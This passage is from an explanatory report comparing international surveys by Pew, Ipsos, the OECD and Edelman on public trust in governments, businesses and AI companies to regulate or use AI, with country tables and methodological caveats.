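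The difference in survey dates is a more plausible explanation for South Africa than it was for the United States, since more than two years separate the Queensland fieldwork from Pew's. In 2022 the African National Congress had a parliamentary majority of its own. By 2025 it governed with the Democratic Alliance, long its main opponent, and four smaller parties. Supporters of governing parties are more trusting in most of the countries Pew surveyed, and a broad coalition has more supporters. The Melbourne team surveyed South Africa again for its 2025 study, which offers a rough check. South Africa was not among the 13 countries where at least half of respondents lacked confidence in their government. That is consistent with a rise in confidence, although even a very small rise would have been enough to produce this result.

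Sampling could matter more in South Africa than in the United States. Pew interviewed South Africans in person, and 34% of them had heard nothing about AI. The online surveys will have missed many of these people. Pew could check whether including them raises its trust figure by comparing frequent internet users in its South African sample with everyone else. If the frequent users trusted their country less to regulate AI, the difference in samples would explain part of the gap between Pew's figure and those of the online surveys.

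### Emerging and advanced economies in the two surveys

The next table compares the two surveys in all 21 countries that both covered. It groups the countries by the International Monetary Fund's classification, as the Melbourne team does. The figures are the percentages of respondents who trusted their own government (Ipsos) or their own country (Pew) to regulate AI. Ipsos's British figure excludes Northern Ireland.

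| | Ipsos | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced economies (average)** | **44** | **55** |
| Australia | 46 | 65 |
| Canada | 40 | 64 |
| France | 42 | 47 |
| Germany | 49 | 70 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 |
| Japan | 32 | 41 |
| Netherlands | 48 | 68 |
| South Korea | 46 | 55 |
| Spain | 55 | 55 |
| Sweden | 46 | 55 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 57 |
| United States | 31 | 44 |
| **Emerging economies (average)** | **57** | **57** |
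| Argentina | 61 | 33 |
| Brazil | 48 | 36 |
| Hungary | 33 | 56 |
| India | 65 | 89 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 74 |
| Mexico | 67 | 50 |
| Poland | 61 | 53 |
| South Africa | 55 | 64 |
| Türkiye | 48 | 60 |

In Ipsos's data, trust in governments to regulate AI is 13 points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones. In Pew's data, the difference is only 2 points. The choice of countries can't explain this discrepancy, because both comparisons use the same countries.

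If asking about "the government" lowers trust everywhere, as it seems to in the United States, then something else must be raising Ipsos's figures in emerging economies. The cause may be respondents' tendency to agree with statements (acquiescence) or the survey's reliance on the connected population in several of these countries. This would fit the results in Latin America, where Ipsos is 28 points above Pew in Argentina, 17 in Mexico and 12 in Brazil, but not those in India and Hungary, where Pew is more than 20 points higher. People in richer countries may also distinguish more sharply between their country and its government. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

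Across the 21 countries, the correlation between the two surveys' figures is only about 0.3, and without India and Indonesia it is roughly zero. A country's rank in one survey is therefore a poor guide to its rank in the other. But India and Indonesia rank near the top in both surveys, and the United States and Japan near the bottom, so their rankings deserve more confidence than, say, Argentina's.

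### Government agencies' own use of AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked about governments' own use of AI in its 2025 survey on trust in public institutions. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 their confidence that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts answers of 6 and above as confident.

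On average, 43% were confident that AI would lead to services better suited to individual needs, and 42% that it would cut costs. Fewer were confident of human oversight of critical decisions (37%), fair treatment (35%), openness about where agencies use AI (34%) or protection of personal information (32%). The largest group, 35%, were not confident of any of the six, and 22% were confident of five or six.

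These figures are well below the Melbourne study's finding that 58% of people in advanced economies had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI. Part of the difference arises because the OECD treats the middle answer as neutral. People may also express more doubt when asked about specific outcomes than when asked a general question. In the Melbourne study, at least 65% of people in Norway had confidence in their government, but in the OECD's survey more than 40% had low confidence in its use of AI.

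People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in government are not consistently more optimistic than others. South Korea and Switzerland are notably positive, while Estonia, Iceland and Norway are among the more sceptical countries.

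## The Edelman Trust Barometer: business, government and the management of innovation

Richard Edelman, chief executive of the public relations firm Edelman, started the Trust Barometer after the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted to compare trust in non-governmental organisations (NGOs) with trust in business, government and the media, and surveyed 1,300 "thought leaders" in five countries. The survey now covers the general public in 28 countries but still compares trust in the same four institutions.

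The Trust Index is the average of the percentages of people who trust business, NGOs, the media and government "to do what is right" (6 or above on a nine-point scale). In the United States, 54% trust business, 50% NGOs, 44% the media and 39% government, so the index is 47. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) labels scores of 60 or more "trust", 50 to 59 "neutral" and below 50 "distrust".

The index can hide large differences between institutions. South Africa's score of 54 combines 69% for business with 33% for government, the widest such gap among the 28 countries. But government scores well above business in Singapore and Saudi Arabia, and 1 to 3 points above it in China, the United Arab Emirates, Sweden and South Korea.

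### Innovation in the 2024 edition

Edelman (2024) surveyed about 32,000 people in 28 countries in November 2023. The 2024 edition focused on innovation and included AI as one example, alongside green energy, gene-based medicine and genetically modified food. The results are now three years old, and most of the findings about institutions concern new technology in general.

| What Edelman asked | Subject | Result (%) | Countries |
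|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in each institution to ensure that society introduces innovations well | Innovation in general | Business 59, NGOs 54, government 50, media 48 | 26 |
| Whether regulators lack the understanding to regulate emerging technologies effectively | Innovation in general | True: 59 | 28 |
| Trust in each group to tell the truth about innovations | Innovation in general | Scientists 74, "someone like me" 74, company technical experts 66, NGO representatives 54, CEOs 51, journalists 47, government leaders 45 | 26 |
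| Trust in technology companies to do what is right | The technology industry | 76 | 28 |
| Trust in AI | AI | 50 | 28 |
| Feelings about AI | AI | Embrace 30, reject 35 | 28 |

Business was the institution most trusted to introduce innovations, but its score was just below the 60% that Edelman labels "trust". It led government by 9 points on this question, compared with 14 points on general trust, where business averaged about 62% and government 48%. Both comparisons cover 26 countries and exclude China and Saudi Arabia, where Edelman did not ask about government.

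The 59% who doubted regulators' understanding did not necessarily want less regulation. In 22 countries, an average of 60% said they would trust business more with technological change if it worked in partnership with government. The 59% may also have been raised by respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements, because agreeing with this one meant criticising regulators.

Edelman also asked who should have a big role in managing innovation. Scientists came first at 77%, followed by technical experts at 74% and academics at 66%. CEOs and government leaders tied at 60%, even though the public trusted business more than government.

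### Technology companies and AI companies

In the 2024 edition, 76% of respondents trusted technology companies but only 30% embraced AI. The gap is partly due to the answer scale, which ran from "resistant" and "hesitant" through "comfortable" to "enthusiastic" and "passionate". Edelman counts only the last two as embracing AI, so the 30% excludes people who answered "comfortable".

Trust in technology companies is also a poor guide to trust in the companies that make AI. Fudzilla's *AI firms lose trust* (2024) cites Edelman data in which 53% trusted AI companies, down from 61% five years earlier. In the United States, trust fell from 50% to 35%. People asked about "technology companies" may think of whoever made their phone or laptop, so KPMG's figures on technology companies may also be a poor guide to trust in AI companies.

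Trust in the technology sector fell from 76% in the 2025 edition to 73% in the 2026 edition. Jones (2026) reports in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* that trust rose in China, where it was around 30 points higher than in the United States. The gap between the two countries was even wider for AI companies.

Edelman links resistance to AI to the view that innovation is poorly managed. In 2024, 43% of people who held this view rejected AI, compared with 26% of those who thought innovation was well managed. Rejecting AI could also lead people to think innovation is poorly managed, and the direction of influence is similarly uncertain for the Melbourne team's "drivers" of trust.

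### The 2025 flash poll on AI

In October 2025, Edelman ran an online poll specifically about AI, with about 1,000 people in each of five countries. The resulting report, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), found that 87% of people in China and 67% in Brazil trusted AI, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the United States.

The Chinese figure varied more than the American one. It was about 78% in November 2023, and Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) put it at 72%, 15 points below the flash poll. The American figure stayed between 30% and 32% in all three surveys.

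The poll also asked whom people trusted to tell them the truth about generative AI, which produces text or images. The table gives percentages. In China, Edelman did not ask about regulators or government leaders.

| | Brazil | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone like me | 78 | 87 | 62 | 68 | 68 |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 72 | 87 | 55 | 60 | 53 |
| Technical experts at companies developing AI | 65 | 87 | 47 | 47 | 43 |
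| My CEO (employees only) | 67 | 83 | 46 | 52 | 50 |
| CEOs | 54 | 83 | 33 | 32 | 27 |
| Government regulators | 44 | – | 33 | 36 | 25 |
| Government leaders | 38 | – | 29 | 28 | 24 |

In the three developed countries, people trusted CEOs and regulators about equally. On Edelman's general question, people trust business more than government, by 15 points in the United States and the United Kingdom and by 6 in Germany. This gap is larger partly because people trust business as a whole more than they trust CEOs. Even so, greater general trust in business than in government is weak evidence that people will believe what companies tell them about AI.

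Outside China, experts who work for AI companies scored 7 to 13 points lower than scientists and researchers who study AI, probably because respondents suspect a conflict of interest. In further results from the poll, 60% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans in the United States trusted scientists on AI, while 57% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats trusted their own CEO.

Telling the truth about AI is a narrower task than developing or regulating it. The poll addressed those two tasks more directly when it asked what would make people more enthusiastic about using generative AI. In the United States, 55% said they would be more enthusiastic if they could fully trust the organisations that develop it, and 54% if they could fully trust the people who regulate it. The two figures were within 4 points of each other in every country. Answers to hypothetical questions don't reliably predict behaviour,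 but these answers provide no evidence that people care more about trustworthy developers than about trustworthy regulators.

### Low-income groups and employees in 2026

The Trust Index measures only general trust. In the 2026 edition, it averages 66 in developing countries, up 3 points from a year earlier, and 49 in developed countries, up 1 point.

Edelman also announced that 54% of people on low incomes expected generative AI to leave people like them behind. The figure comes from the five-country flash poll, although the press release presents it among findings from 28 countries. The share was 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in the United States and 59% in Germany, but 36% in China and 33% in Brazil. Respondents had to choose between being left behind and making "great gains", so those who expected AI to make little difference had no suitable answer. The low-income group is the bottom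 quarter of each sample, or only about 250 people per country.

Edelman's most recent findings, in *Trust at Work* (2026), come from a survey of more than 10,000 employees in ten markets. Trust in "my employer" was 74%, down 5 points since August 2024, the first decline Edelman had recorded since 2021. The introduction of AI was the most common major change employees had experienced at work, but this doesn't show that AI caused the decline. Many employees had also been through layoffs or changes of strategy, and 77% worried about losing their jobs.

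### Domestic and foreign companies

The 2026 edition also asked how much people trusted global companies headquartered in particular countries. In Canada, 75% trusted Canadian companies, while trust in companies from the other countries on the list averaged 44%. In China, the figures were 90% and 73%. Domestic companies led by 29 points in Japan and Germany, 16 in the United States and 7 in Brazil. About 300 to 375 people per country answered this question, so each national figure has a margin of error of around 7 points. Brazil's gap could therefore be due to chance, though Canada's is too large for that.

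The question did not mention AI, so any conclusion about AI is an inference. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. If people judge them as they judge other foreign companies, American developers will start at a disadvantage in Canada, Germany and Japan, and a domestic developer could win more trust with a similar product. People might also want their own government to supervise foreign systems more closely.

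Trust in foreign companies varies by home country. Outside the United States, 52% trusted American companies, and outside China, 44% trusted Chinese ones. Canadian, German and Japanese companies all scored 65% or 66%. Two years earlier, the figures were 56% for American companies and 35% for Chinese ones, so the American lead has shrunk from 21 points to 8.

Evidence about particular AI products suggests that foreign ownership matters less than these figures imply. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found high trust in ChatGPT and Gemini, both American, across Africa, South America and Asia. In Japan, where Edelman found one of the widest gaps, each product's share of users rose by 15.5 points in a year, and trust also rose. Distrust was concentrated in rich English-speaking countries, including the United States, where both products are domestic.

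### Edelman's business interest

Edelman sells communications advice to companies, and its reports tend to recommend a leading role for them. The 2026 edition concludes that employers are best placed to bridge social divides. FIR, a podcast for communications professionals, called the data valuable but implied that this conclusion suits Edelman, since businesses could turn to a PR agency for advice on how to do this. A World Economic Forum article (2024) also saw earlier results as encouraging for companies, suggesting that technology companies could "lean on" the high trust in their sector. That advice is doubtful for AI companies, because trust in them is much lower.

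Edelman partly answers the objection by publishing its question wording, sample sizes and margins of error, and by warning that its online samples are skewed where fewer people have internet access. It also disclosed that its French questionnaire mistakenly asked about "authorities" instead of "government" from 2021 to 2023, and it withheld the affected results until it could replace them with modelled estimates. Some of its findings are unflattering to its clients. For example, 67% of people worry that business leaders deliberately mislead them, up from 56% in 2021.

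Even when a survey is open about its method, its choice of institutions affects the ranking. In 2024, business came first on innovation among the four institutions Edelman compared. Universities, which both KPMG studies found to be the most trusted with AI, were not on the list. In Edelman's data, 74% trusted scientists to tell the truth about innovations and 51% trusted CEOs. Business would probably not have come first if universities had been included.
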